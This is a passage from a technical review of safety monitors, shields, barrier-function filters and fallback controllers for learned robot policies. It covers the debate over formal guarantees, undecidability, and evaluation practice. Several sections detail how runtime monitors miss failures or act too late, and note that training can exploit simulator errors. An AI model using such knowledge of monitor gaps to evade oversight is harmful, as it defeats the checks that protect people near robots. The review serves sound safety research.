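The proof uses the same induction as a barrier certificate, but the monitor enforces the one-step condition, so the learned policy does not have to meet it. The monitor accepts an action only if the robot will be in S at the next check. If it rejects the action, the fallback keeps the robot in S. A robot that starts in S is therefore in S at every check, whatever the policy proposes.

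For the cart on a dry floor, S contains every state in which the distance to the person exceeds the stopping distance, v²/4. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s, a cart moving at 2 m/s covers 0.2 m between checks. It needs 1.0 m to stop, so braking must begin at the first check at which the person is 1.2 m away or closer. If the person is 1.25 m away at one check, the cart continues to the next, brakes at 1.05 m and stops 5 cm from the person. The limit also depends on the proposed action. If the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s², the cart will be moving at 2.1 m/s by the next check, so the monitor rejects the action at any distance up to about 1.31 m.

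The proof assumes that the monitor receives the true distance and speed and finishes each check on time. If the distance comes from a camera, it is again subject to perception errors. The proof also assumes dry-floor braking, so on the wet floor the cart hits the person even though the monitor follows its rule correctly.

### Checking the model as the robot moves

A monitor can also look for signs that its model is wrong. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, use a tool called ModelPlex, which starts from a computer-checked safety proof about a control program and a set of differential equations. It generates two checks, each with a proof that the check is correct:

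- The controller monitor tests whether the verified control program permits a proposed action.
- The model monitor compares the states before and after an action and tests whether the equations can explain the change.

Their example is a car that follows another. Let r be the gap between the cars, v the rate at which it grows (negative when the cars are closing), B the follower's acceleration, A its braking, and T the longest time between checks. The controller monitor permits acceleration only if

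r + vT − BT²/2 ≥ (v − BT)²/(2A)

The left side is the gap after T seconds of acceleration, and the right side is the distance needed to brake from the speed reached by then. For the cart, with v = −2, B = 0, T = 0.1 and A = 2, the formula gives the same 1.2 m as before.

Fulton and Platzer call their method justified speculative control. While the observed motion agrees with the model, a learning system may choose any action that the controller monitor permits. They prove that if the environment always behaves as modelled, every state the system reaches is safe, even during training. Once a step disagrees with the model, the system may take any action, and the theorem no longer applies.

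They reason, correctly, that restrictions derived from a wrong model are no longer justified, but the restrictions may still be useful. When the cart's brakes turn out to be weaker than expected, full braking is still its best action, and allowing it to try something else makes matters worse.

In Fulton and Platzer's simulation, ordinary learning produced a policy that crashed from 10,492 of 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps. With the monitors there were no crashes, but from 12,375 of the 12,848 states the following car braked so much that it lost the car in front. Fulton and Platzer then deliberately violated the model by moving the cars two units closer together with 5% probability, and the policy trained with monitors crashed from five starting states. In a separate comparison with 50% probability, it crashed from 41. A variant that rewarded the system for returning to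 states that fit the model reduced this to 34. The theorem doesn't cover the results with disturbances, so they are only empirical.

A model monitor would detect that the floor is wet, but too late for the cart to stop before reaching the person. A cart cruising at constant speed moves the same way on wet and dry floors, so the monitor can't detect the difference until the cart brakes. Suppose it starts braking 1.2 m from the person. A tenth of a second later, the model predicts a speed of 1.8 m/s, the sensor measures 1.9 m/s, and the monitor raises an alarm. By then the person is 1.0 m away and the cart needs another 1.8 m to stop. Even an alarm at 1.2 m would have been too late, because stopping on the wet floor takes 2.0 m. Briefly testing the full brakes 4 m from the person would have revealed the reduced braking early enough, but only if the floor was equally wet in both places.

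In their later paper *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that earlier methods, including their own, give no formal guarantee once the model's assumptions fail. They propose starting with several models and taking only actions that are safe under all of them. The system drops any model that an observation contradicts. A cart with a dry-floor model and a wet-floor model would at first have to brake by 2.2 m, but could drive closer once a brake test had ruled out the wet floor. One version of the algorithm favours actions that eliminate models quickly.

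The guarantee requires one of the models to be accurate. If the floor is dry at first and wet near the person, neither "dry everywhere" nor "wet everywhere" is accurate. A brake test on the dry part would then rule out "wet everywhere", the only model that made the cart brake early enough.

### What each filter has to know

Shields, barrier-function filters and statistical shielding all override unsafe actions, but they need different models. A shield in the strict sense is built from a temporal-logic specification and an abstraction of the environment, according to Fulton and Platzer's description of the work of Alshiekh and colleagues. For the cart, the abstraction might be a table that lists which floor zones it can reach from each zone in one step. If the cart can slide across two zones in a step but the table allows only one, the shield may act too late.

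A control-barrier-function filter adjusts the policy's command by as little as possible, where a simplex monitor would switch to another controller. It uses a function h that is positive in safe states. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a filter that picks the velocity command u closest to the policy's own that satisfies

∇h · u ≥ −αh

∇h is the slope of h in each direction, and the constant α sets how quickly the robot may approach danger. If h is the cart's distance d to the person and α is 1 per second, the speed limit in metres per second equals the distance in metres, so it is 2 m/s at 2 m and 1 m/s at 1 m. The cart slows down smoothly and never reaches the person. This assumes that the cart reaches each commanded speed instantly. But a cart travelling at the limit 2 m from the person must brake at 2 m/s² to stay within it, which it cannot do on the wet floor.

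Statistical model predictive shielding, developed by Bastani and colleagues, tests each action in simulation before the robot takes it, so S does not have to be computed in advance. The software repeatedly simulates the action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, drawing new disturbances for each run. It accepts the action only if every run safely reaches a region where a simple balancing controller can provably hold the robot.

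| Method | What it has to know | What follows if that is right |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | An abstraction that includes every possible transition | The specified violation never happens |
| Barrier-function filter | Equations for how each command changes the state | The robot stays where h is not negative |
| ModelPlex monitors | Differential equations and a verified control program | Every state is safe |
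| Statistical shielding | Approximate equations, bounded random disturbances that can be sampled, and a limit on how fast the equations change | The robot stays safe with a chosen probability |

Achieving the probability in the last row takes a lot of computation. With 59 simulated runs per action, there is at most a 5% chance of accepting an action from which the fallback fails more than 5% of the time, but this bound covers only one check. To keep both risks at 5% over a run of unlimited length, the theorem requires each check to be stricter than the last, and the 200th would need about 18.5 million simulated runs. Bastani and colleagues expect practical systems to keep the number fixed and accept a guarantee per step. Even at the 5% setting, their software took an average of 0.39 s to choose an action, during which the cart would travel 78 cm.

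The researchers simulated a cart balancing a pole and a bicycle avoiding obstacles, and the shielded policy stayed safe in all 100 rollouts of each test. In about half of the bicycle rollouts, though, the shield stopped the bicycle and it made no further progress. The researchers also tested a simulated cheetah and ant. They had no explicit equations for these robots and estimated the balancing region from samples, so the safety theorem does not cover them.

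### Training with a filter and then removing it

A filter can also help train a policy. Yang and colleagues trained policies to cross a simulated two-dimensional space with obstacles. In some versions, a barrier-function filter corrected unsafe commands during training, and in some, the policy lost reward for proposing them. They then measured how often each policy reached its goal in 1,000 random test environments.

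| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy with no safety training, presumably because it had learned to rely on the filter's corrections. Most of the safe behaviour that remains after removal comes from the reward. Adding the filter to the reward gained 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The filter seems to matter more when the agent's motion is uncertain. In tests with random motion errors, the result was 91.7% with both and 87.6% with the reward alone.

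Yang and colleagues used the combined method to train a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation, then ran the physical robot without a filter. They left the filter out because noisy state estimates and limited onboard computing power make explicit filters hard to use on hardware. The robot walked around obstacles even when its operator's command would have taken it into them. It also climbed steps 30 cm high, on which a policy trained without the barrier function stumbled.

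No formal guarantee remains for the unfiltered robot. The paper's theorem covers a point that moves exactly as commanded, with a filter that is always on. Even for this point, it allows h to fall slightly below zero, by an amount that shrinks as the time steps get shorter. It does not cover the neural network or the legs, which may fail to produce the commanded motion. Any guarantee for the unfiltered robot would have to come from counting failures in repeated trials. Yang and colleagues do not say how many hardware runs they did, so those runs give no bound on the failure rate. In the two-dimensional tests, 7.3% of unfiltered runs failed, which gives a 95% upper confidence limit of just under 9% on the failure rate in random environments of that kind.

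### Robots that cannot simply stop

Stopping works as a fallback for the cart because a stationary cart is usually harmless. A walking robot that cuts power to its motors falls over and may land on someone, and a drone that stops its propellers falls.

Bastani and colleagues design the fallback controller to bring the robot to an equilibrium, a state in which the right commands keep it at rest. Their examples include a car with its brakes on, a landed quadcopter and a walking robot standing upright. The car and the quadcopter need no further control, but the walking robot has to keep balancing. Its sensors, computer and motors must therefore keep working throughout the emergency, and an emergency stop that disconnects the motors would make it fall.

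The robot also has little time to recover. If its centre of mass is 0.7 m above its ankles and the ankles go limp, a small lean doubles about every 0.19 s, so a fallback that starts 0.4 s late has to correct a lean more than four times as large. Mid-stride, the robot may have to put a foot down before it can stand still. The set S then depends on the position and speed of every joint and on where the feet can find support, which makes it far harder to compute than the cart's v²/4. The statistical method does not need S in advance, but it needs an accurate simulation of foot contact that runs much faster than real time.

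Stopping can also be unsafe for wheeled robots. A cart that brakes for a person may stop in the path of a forklift, and a robotaxi that stops in a freeway lane is an obstacle. The specification has to define where the robot may stop, and the fallback controller has to be able to get it there.

### Learned monitors for vision-language-action models

For many household tasks, nobody can write down S or the equations of motion, so researchers instead build monitors that check the policy's behaviour for signs of failure. The induction does not work for these monitors, because an action they accept may still lead to harm.

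In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that checks whether the network's internal activity looks unlike anything in its training data and how much successive plans disagree where they overlap. The monitor adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each decision and needs no examples of failure. The team sets the alarm thresholds by conformal calibration. Without recorded failures, this method can limit false alarms but not missed failures.

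Seligmann and colleagues tested their monitor on six tasks with physical robots, using two policies and about 80 rollouts of each. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a monitor that perfectly separates failed runs from successful ones. Scores ranged from 0.63 for sorting out cups with one policy to 1.00 for a kitchen task with the other. The monitor can miss a robot that fails calmly, such as by ignoring an instruction. The team states that neither their monitor nor any they compared it with gives a formal guarantee, and that nobody should rely on theirs alone around people.

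Detecting a failure is useful only if something can still be done about it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested this with 1,562 simulated runs of two policies. They saved the simulator's state at regular intervals, then retried the failed runs many times from each saved state. One of their monitors raises an alarm when the gripper has not moved by more than a centimetre for a while. They tuned it to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs.

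| Progress monitor | OpenVLA-OFT policy | π₀.₅ policy |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with an alarm | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Successful runs with a false alarm | 7.25% | 7.04% |
| Average step of the alarm in failed runs, out of 220 | 133 | 129 |
| Highest false-alarm rate at which stopping saves time | 1.01% | 0.45% |

The alarms tended to come late. Of the 66 failed runs with OpenVLA-OFT, only 34 contained any moment from which the robot had a good chance of succeeding, either by carrying on or by first opening its gripper and backing away. In half of those 34 runs, the last such moment came by step 64. Opening the gripper and backing away made more of the 66 runs recoverable, but with a deliberately weakened policy it reduced the number of recoverable runs from 51 to 41 out of 87.

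Another monitor, which reads the network's internal activity, gave false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs, although the team had also tuned it for a 5% false-alarm rate. For the two policies at full strength, the team could not show that any monitor was better than never intervening. Most of the monitors had good scores on standard detection metrics, but a monitor that only measures how long a run lasted gets a perfect score, because all the failed runs ended by running out of time.

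Every failure in the study was a timeout, so its results cover wasted time but not harm. If each alarm in a failed OpenVLA-OFT run also came early enough to prevent damage equivalent to one reset, the paper's cost model implies that stopping would be worthwhile at false-alarm rates up to about 11%. The monitor's rate of 7.25% would then be acceptable.

Some systems check actions before the robot carries them out. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to score each short sequence of actions and has the policy generate another if the score is too low. On 100,459 simulated action sequences, the network let through 2.0% of the invalid ones and rejected 4.91% of the valid ones. The valid and invalid labels came from a second network's estimate of whether an action helps or hurts the task, so the 2.0% measures disagreement between the two networks, not accidents. With the filter,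 average success on four groups of simulated tasks rose from 30.79% to 37.62%.

This filter has no fallback controller, so if it rejects five candidates in a row, the robot carries out the one with the best score. The filter is also off for the first 20 steps of each run. One check takes about 184 milliseconds, in which the cart would travel 37 cm.

A filter that checks only the next action can also approve one that leaves the robot no safe way to continue. For example, a cart moving at 2 m/s, 0.9 m from a person, has not hit anyone yet but can no longer avoid a collision. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, call an action a "safe dead end" if it passes the immediate safety check but leaves the policy no way to finish the task safely. Their software intervenes when the policy is about to repeat an action that has failed or caused a collision, or when another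 warning rule applies. It then ranks the alternatives partly by how likely they seem to leave a safe way forward.

In six simulated household settings, this method reduced the average safety cost, which counts events such as collisions, by between 1.9% and 57.5%. Success rates stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. A filter that considered only immediate safety reduced the cost more in every setting, by 36% to 88%, but lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points. The theory behind the ranking assumes that the scores are sufficiently accurate, but the software uses heuristic scores that are not guaranteed to be. If no alternative passes the checks, the robot carries out the policy's original action, even if it leads to a dead end.

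Proofs are easier to get for a robot's high-level plans. An instruction such as "go to the hall" does not mention the rooms on the way, so a monitor that checks only the instruction may approve a route through a construction area. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) expands each instruction into every route that the navigation software might take on a map, and checks them all. If no route breaks the safety rule, *GARV* issues a certificate, which is a proof provided that the map and the safety rule are right and the list of possible routes is complete.

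In 28 constructed cases with one fixed route each, the expansion exposed all 12 hidden hazards and raised no false alarms on 14 safe plans. In a further 14 cases, a language model wrote the plans and another system supplied the safety rules. Two of these plans contained a hidden hazard, and the expansion exposed both, but five cases ended in interface errors without a verdict. Das and colleagues ran every test offline on fixed maps, without a physical robot. If a corridor closed after the map was made, it would still count as open, and the certificate would not stop the robot from driving into it.

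## The dispute over proofs about the physical world

*GARV*'s certificates are only as reliable as its map, and every other proof described so far depends on a model in the same way. Researchers disagree about how useful such a proof is once the robot is in a real building. Much of the argument concerns Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal that AI systems in general, including robots, should come with proofs or sound probability bounds.

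### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues build each guarantee from three components. A world model, their term for an environment model, describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model. Their definition sets a condition on each component:

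- The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof, a probability bound or an asymptotic guarantee, which is an estimate that approaches the right answer as computing time grows.
- The world model covers all potential future effects that matter to the specification and, "if feasible", overapproximates them conservatively.

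A conservative model allows everything that can happen in the real world, and possibly more. If the worst floor in a warehouse lets the cart brake at 1.2 m/s², a model that allows any deceleration of at least 1 m/s² is conservative, but one that fixes it at 2 m/s² is not. A proof in a conservative model also holds for the real cart. Where conservatism isn't feasible, the definition requires only that the model include the relevant effects. The model may describe those effects wrongly, in which case the robot can hit someone even though the proof is valid.

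The paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, a sound bound on the failure probability at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read at level 10. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or higher. Asymptotic convergence alone is at level 6, so some guarantees that meet the definition do not count as strong. World models are ranked from 0 to 5, with a trained black-box simulator at level 1 and a formally verified abstraction of the laws of physics at level 4. One system can mix levels, for example by modelling its own hardware rigorously and people loosely.

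Two of the paper's examples are a self-driving car and a household robot. The car's world model contains formal models of other road users, the weather and the car's own parts, and a backup system has a smaller specification that relies on weaker assumptions. The household robot has to clean, fetch things and move around people without harming them. The paper describes this robot's world model in one sentence, which lists the variety of homes and the constraints on the robot. Most of the problem is describing the variety of homes mathematically, and the example doesn't include a method for doing so.

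### What has followed so far

The main programme pursuing the idea is *Safeguarded AI*, which has £59 million from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its theory projects include SAINT, on certifying AI agents that act in the world, and a project on supermartingale certificates, which are closely related to the barrier functions that bound a robot's risk under random disturbances.

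The agency had also planned to spend £18 million on machine learning that could use these tools. It cancelled that part and put the money into the tools themselves. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the cancellation to the speed of general AI progress. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan of May 2026, makes cybersecurity the first application and lists robotics in human environments only in an appendix of possible domains. For physical systems, the plan describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller that engineers would certify as one system, but it reports no finished example.

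Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, as a precedent. It put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. But the proofs covered only the software and did not show that the helicopter would stay clear of a power line.

A study by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett comes closer to a physical guarantee. Clark Barrett also co-wrote the proposal. The study's simulated car, which brakes using camera images, has all three components, but nothing formally connects its world model to a real camera.

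### Dickson's objection and Omohundro's reply

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that nobody will obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods. A proof works on symbols and rules, but the sciences that describe bodies and materials have no complete set of rules. Even with complete rules, a prover would need far more detailed measurements of the starting conditions than anyone can collect.

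Dickson also argues from experience. If it were practical to prove that a drone cannot hurt anyone, somebody would probably be selling such a proof, because it would be worth a great deal of money. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had formally verified the onboard software, but they had no proof about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. A proof also describes a design, so someone still has to check that the actual machine matches it, and keep checking as parts such as the brakes wear.

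Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replies that the relevant physics is known. The standard model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything at everyday energies, and engineers' equations for bearings, fluids and beams are based on those theories. People trust bridges because the designers followed rules derived from such equations. Software can prove that a design follows the rules, and anyone can check the proof without trusting the designer.

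Omohundro adds that engineers don't need a method that can verify every possible machine, because they can design machines to be easy to verify. A proof also doesn't have to simulate everything. For example, engineers can use conservation of energy to prove a limit on how far a weight on a spring can ever swing, without computing its path.

The history of bridges partly supports him. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. However, a low failure rate is not a guarantee, and this one is low partly because bridge designers want their bridges to stand. Training a robot policy searches for whatever scores well, which can include behaviour that exploits errors in a simulator. Design rules that work for well-meaning engineers may have gaps that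 such a search would find.

Known physical laws also don't supply the values needed to apply them. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics is insufficient for safety, because the outcome also depends on the initial conditions. The formula for stopping distance, v²/2a, is centuries old, but it can't be used to predict the deceleration a on a floor the robot has yet to cross.

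Omohundro and Dickson disagree less about robots than about proofs in general. Omohundro says that proving how autonomous vehicles should navigate cities is not among his first targets. He would start with secure software and tamper-proof hardware. Dickson also sees a role for formal verification in secure software, but his doubts about matching a proof to a particular machine still apply to tamper-proof hardware.

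### Where physics gives firm limits

Physics limits what a machine can do, which helps when the danger is that it does too much. Suppose the cart weighs 100 kg and its motor delivers at most 100 W. If it starts from rest on a level floor, its kinetic energy after t seconds is at most 100t joules, so its speed is at most

v = √(2Pt/m)

where P is the motor's power and m the cart's mass. After one second, that is 1.41 m/s. This holds for every policy, including one with 552 billion parameters, and no verifier has to examine the network.

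Robot arms allow similar proofs. If the motor's electronics limit a joint to 30 newton-metres, the joint can press with at most 50 newtons at a point 0.6 m away, provided that the arm moves slowly and gravity doesn't add to the force. A fast arm can hit harder because of its kinetic energy, which for 4 kg of moving mass is 2 joules at 1 m/s but 0.125 joules at 0.25 m/s. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes safety bounds of this kind, which the hardware enforces whatever state the software is in.

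Even these proofs depend on facts about the site. A ramp that drops by 10 cm adds 98 joules to the cart's energy, nearly as much as the motor can add in a second. The proofs also depend on measurements of how much energy injures a person, which cannot be derived from the laws of motion.

Braking is harder to prove safe because the danger is that the robot does too little. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, tyres on a level floor cannot slow the cart at more than about 7.8 m/s². From 2 m/s it therefore needs at least 0.26 m to stop, which proves that no policy can avoid a person who appears 20 cm ahead. A proof of safety needs the lowest possible grip, and no law of nature keeps that above zero on a floor where somebody may spill oil.

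Engineers can reduce the problem by design, as Omohundro suggests. On ice, where the cart can brake at no more than 0.2 m/s², a mechanical governor that limits its speed to 0.3 m/s cuts its stopping distance from 10 m to 0.225 m. This is well within the 1.2 m at which its policy starts braking. The proof now covers dry, wet and icy floors, but the cart moves at 15% of its former speed.

### What a person will do and what an object is

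No equation can predict whether a warehouse worker will step into the aisle. A proof can instead cover a set of possible behaviours, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, but someone has to choose the set. For example, a robot cart moving at 2 m/s might take one second to stop on a dry floor. If the set includes people running as fast as the best sprinters, about 12 m/s, the cart must start braking when a person is 13 m away to be sure of stopping before they reach it.

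If people walk at no more than 1.6 m/s, a distance of 2.6 m is enough. That distance is practical in a warehouse, but it relies on an assumption about how people behave, which fails if a worker runs for the door. Fences and a rule against running make the assumption more likely to hold, but neither is likely to work for long in a family kitchen.

Identifying objects raises a different problem, because the laws of motion contain no term for "person" or "medicine". The cart can avoid this problem by keeping its distance from everything. A household robot has to touch things, so it must distinguish a pile of laundry from one with a child underneath. For such concepts, Dalrymple and colleagues describe specifications written in logic that use neural networks to determine which physical states count as, say, a person. A proof based on such a specification is only as reliable as the network's classifications,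 which engineers can test but currently cannot prove correct.

Young argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. This seems right for household robots, since a grip that steadies one person on the stairs may bruise another. A team can prove that the gripper's force never exceeds 50 newtons. That proof is useful, but it is a narrower claim than the "no harm" in the household example. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger against a general household robot than against a slow cart with a speed governor.

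### Whether the method only moves the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, makes a more basic objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the three-part method only moves the problem, because its users still have to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

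He also considers model weights intractable to reason about, even in networks with only a few billion parameters. He warns that proofs can be irrelevant to the actual program if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers. The verification competitions support both points, since their largest closed-loop controllers had 1,000 neurons and rounding affected some of the results. He still wants to keep formal verification as one of several methods, as do Dalrymple and colleagues.

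The best defence of these proofs is that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and a proof requires them to be written down. A team that reports 300 successful stops by a robot cart assumes that future floors will resemble the tested ones, but may not specify in what respect. A proof has to include an explicit assumption, such as "deceleration is at least 2 m/s²". A safety inspector can dispute that assumption, a conformance test can refute it, and a runtime monitor can check it during operation, though it may detect a violation too late to prevent the cart from hitting someone.

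Moving the problem can also make it easier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well. Similarly, a stopping formula and a minimum deceleration are simpler than three billion weights, and they stay the same when developers retrain the network.

This reply applies only to assumptions that somebody wrote down. The first one-line proof about the cart left out the computer's delay, and an inspector who read only the stated numbers could have missed the omission. The reply also works poorly when the world model is itself a large neural network, because the inspector then has two sets of weights to check. For a warehouse cart, the explicit model is probably worth the effort. For a household robot, nobody has yet written a world model that an inspector could usefully check, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies. Both cases need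 threat modelling, because engineers have to think of hazards such as wet floors before they can include them in the model.

### Undecidability

Some researchers argue that verified AI is mathematically impossible. Their argument is about computation, so it is separate from the doubts about modelling floors and people, which would remain even if a computer could solve every verification problem instantly.

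The main result is Rice's theorem of 1953. It implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a robot controller might carry out a long calculation and drive at the nearest person if the calculation ever finishes. Deciding whether this robot is safe means deciding whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every calculation.

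*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends this argument to a general AI that can run any program and rewrite itself. A universal verifier is still impossible if the AI is limited to finite hardware, because by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. An algorithm also cannot always tell in advance whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. A second general AI that supervised the first would have the same problem.

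These theorems limit verifiers that must give a correct answer for every system. They don't prevent a proof about one fixed network over a finite horizon, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for any specific, fixed finite structure. Suppose the cart's policy reads distance and speed as 16-bit numbers, which gives about 4.3 billion possible pairs of readings. If the braking rate is fixed and the policy makes 100 decisions in ten seconds, simulating a run from each pair takes about 430 billion network evaluations, or about seven minutes at a billion evaluations per second.

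That brute-force check is infeasible for a camera, because even a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible values. The question is still decidable in principle. A network of ReLU units uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. If the equations of motion are polynomials and time advances in steps, "no collision within 100 steps" can be written as a statement about real numbers using only these operations, and Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides all such statements. Over an unlimited horizon the general question can become undecidable, because even simple closed-loop systems can simulate a computer. A barrier certificate can still prove safety in individual cases.

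A practical verifier can also return "don't know", which a universal verifier is not allowed to do. CORA did this when its reachable set for the docking spacecraft grew too large. Engineers can then change the design until they get a proof, which is Omohundro's answer to the undecidability argument.

Computing time is a more serious limit for robots. Gumbau Mezquita shows that checking even one fixed system can be intractable in the worst case, and Young reports that simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying itself are NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Ordinary cases can still be solvable, and α,β-CROWN settled 95% of its competition problems. But most of the networks in those problems were far smaller than a vision-language-action model, and no theorem guarantees that larger problems will be equally manageable.

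Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for any verifier that only observes a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs, one can construct a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly elsewhere. The floor with slick patches between the readings is a similar case. The paper then extends the conclusion to every verifier that finishes in finite time, on the grounds that no algorithm can inspect infinitely many inputs. That doesn't follow, because a verifier can also read the weights. The linear bounds on the small braking policy covered all of the infinitely many distances between 0.8 and 1.2 m in a few lines of arithmetic.

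The result about self-modification matters for robots that keep learning. If developers update a policy once a week, they can verify each version before releasing it. Gumbau Mezquita counts the wait as a drawback, but it is a minor one for weekly updates. A robot that changes its own weights while working cannot wait for a new proof after every change. It can still learn behind a fixed monitor and fallback controller. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this form of shielding as a way to avoid the theorem's restriction, though the robot loses some capacity for self-improvement.

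## What roboticists, verification researchers and safety standards accept as evidence

What counts as evidence that a robot is safe depends partly on who is judging. Roboticists mostly trust runs on the physical robot. Verification researchers trust deductions from a stated model, and safety assessors want an argument that also covers the site and the people who maintain the robot.

### Success rates and what they leave out

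Robot-learning papers usually support their claims with a success rate, the percentage of runs in which the robot completed its task. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) object that papers commonly give little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the definition of success. They use their own robots at the Toyota Research Institute to show how much readers can miss when a paper omits each of these details.

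Three members of a research group watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success. The group recommends that whoever designed the behaviour write down the success criterion in advance and that someone else score the runs, because a second person is more likely to notice vague wording.

Starting conditions can matter more than the policy. Two shirt-folding policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth, so testing one from the easy positions and the other from the hard ones would have made them look very different. In runs from the same four starting positions, the first policy succeeded 13 times out of 20 before the laboratory was reorganised and 0 times out of 8 afterwards. A drop that large would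 have about a 0.2% chance of occurring if nothing relevant had changed. The researchers suspect that changes in the surroundings affected the policy.

A success rate also doesn't measure safety. In one of the team's tests, the robot had to put an energy bar on a tray, and collisions with other objects did not count as failures. Wan and colleagues report that, across the benchmarks that check safety separately, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

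### Whether reporting has improved

The evidence since 2024 is patchy. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) examined 13 papers that evaluate vision-language-action models. They typically used 10 to 20 runs per condition, and none gave a confidence interval or a paired statistical test. Some of these papers predate the 2024 recommendations. Arkhangelskiy also works for a robotics company and used these findings to argue for a new benchmark.

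*Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, an October 2026 review, calls the recommendations of Kress-Gazit and colleagues the field's reference protocol and names prominent benchmarks that fall short of it. RoboArena, for example, collects thousands of rollouts at seven institutions but reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. The review adds that the sample size for a claim about unfamiliar objects should be the number of objects, not the number of attempts, for the same reason that 300 stops on ten floors amount to only ten trials.

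Other papers disclose their small samples without enlarging them. *NoTVLA* (2025) runs 20 trials per method on each real-robot task but omits intervals "to keep the reporting compact". For a success rate near 50%, 20 trials leave an uncertainty of about 22 percentage points either way. *RoboLab* (2026) uses ten runs per task, puts the uncertainty for a single task at about 30 points, and recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about individual tasks.

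A few recent papers report much more. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) gives counts with 95% intervals and checks whether repeated tests and retrained copies of a policy differ by more than chance. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) reports that 5 of 200 simulated scenarios registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a policy that does nothing would have scored 2.5%. Those five scenarios were excluded, every claimed success was checked by watching a recording, and the result of each run was released. These papers show that careful reporting is practical, but they don't show how common it has become.

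Better reporting doesn't make up for too few trials. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. Arkhangelskiy gets more information from each run by recording how long the robot took as well as whether it succeeded. With 25 to 30 runs per object, comparing the full distributions of times distinguished two pairs of policies that could not be distinguished by success rate. This helps answer questions about speed and reliability, but not about rare collisions.

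Surveys of practitioners reveal little about what evidence they accept. For *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024) received 55 answers to two questionnaires about whether a set of testing guidelines was clear, applicable and useful. Citing earlier studies, they write that developers prefer real-world experiments because simulators aren't realistic enough. They also consider it impractical or even impossible to guarantee a robot's correct behaviour at design time.

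*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 129 people, 110 of whom had relevant project experience. The survey covered how respondents verified and monitored autonomous components and whether the systems had gone through certification. The answers date from 2019, before vision-language-action models existed, and the team is now repeating the survey.

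### Results relative to a model

Verification researchers judge a proof relative to its environment model and specification, so the proof is still valid if the robot crashes on a type of floor that the model excludes. They object if a paper doesn't state the model, or if the proof is about something other than the program that runs on the robot.

Wan and colleagues describe an example from So and colleagues, who proved that a certain function of the state can serve as a barrier certificate and built a safety filter from it. The theorem applies to the exact function, but the experiments used a neural network that approximates it, without the extra check needed to extend the theorem to the network. By the field's standard, the theorem doesn't cover the filter used in those experiments, even if the filter worked well.

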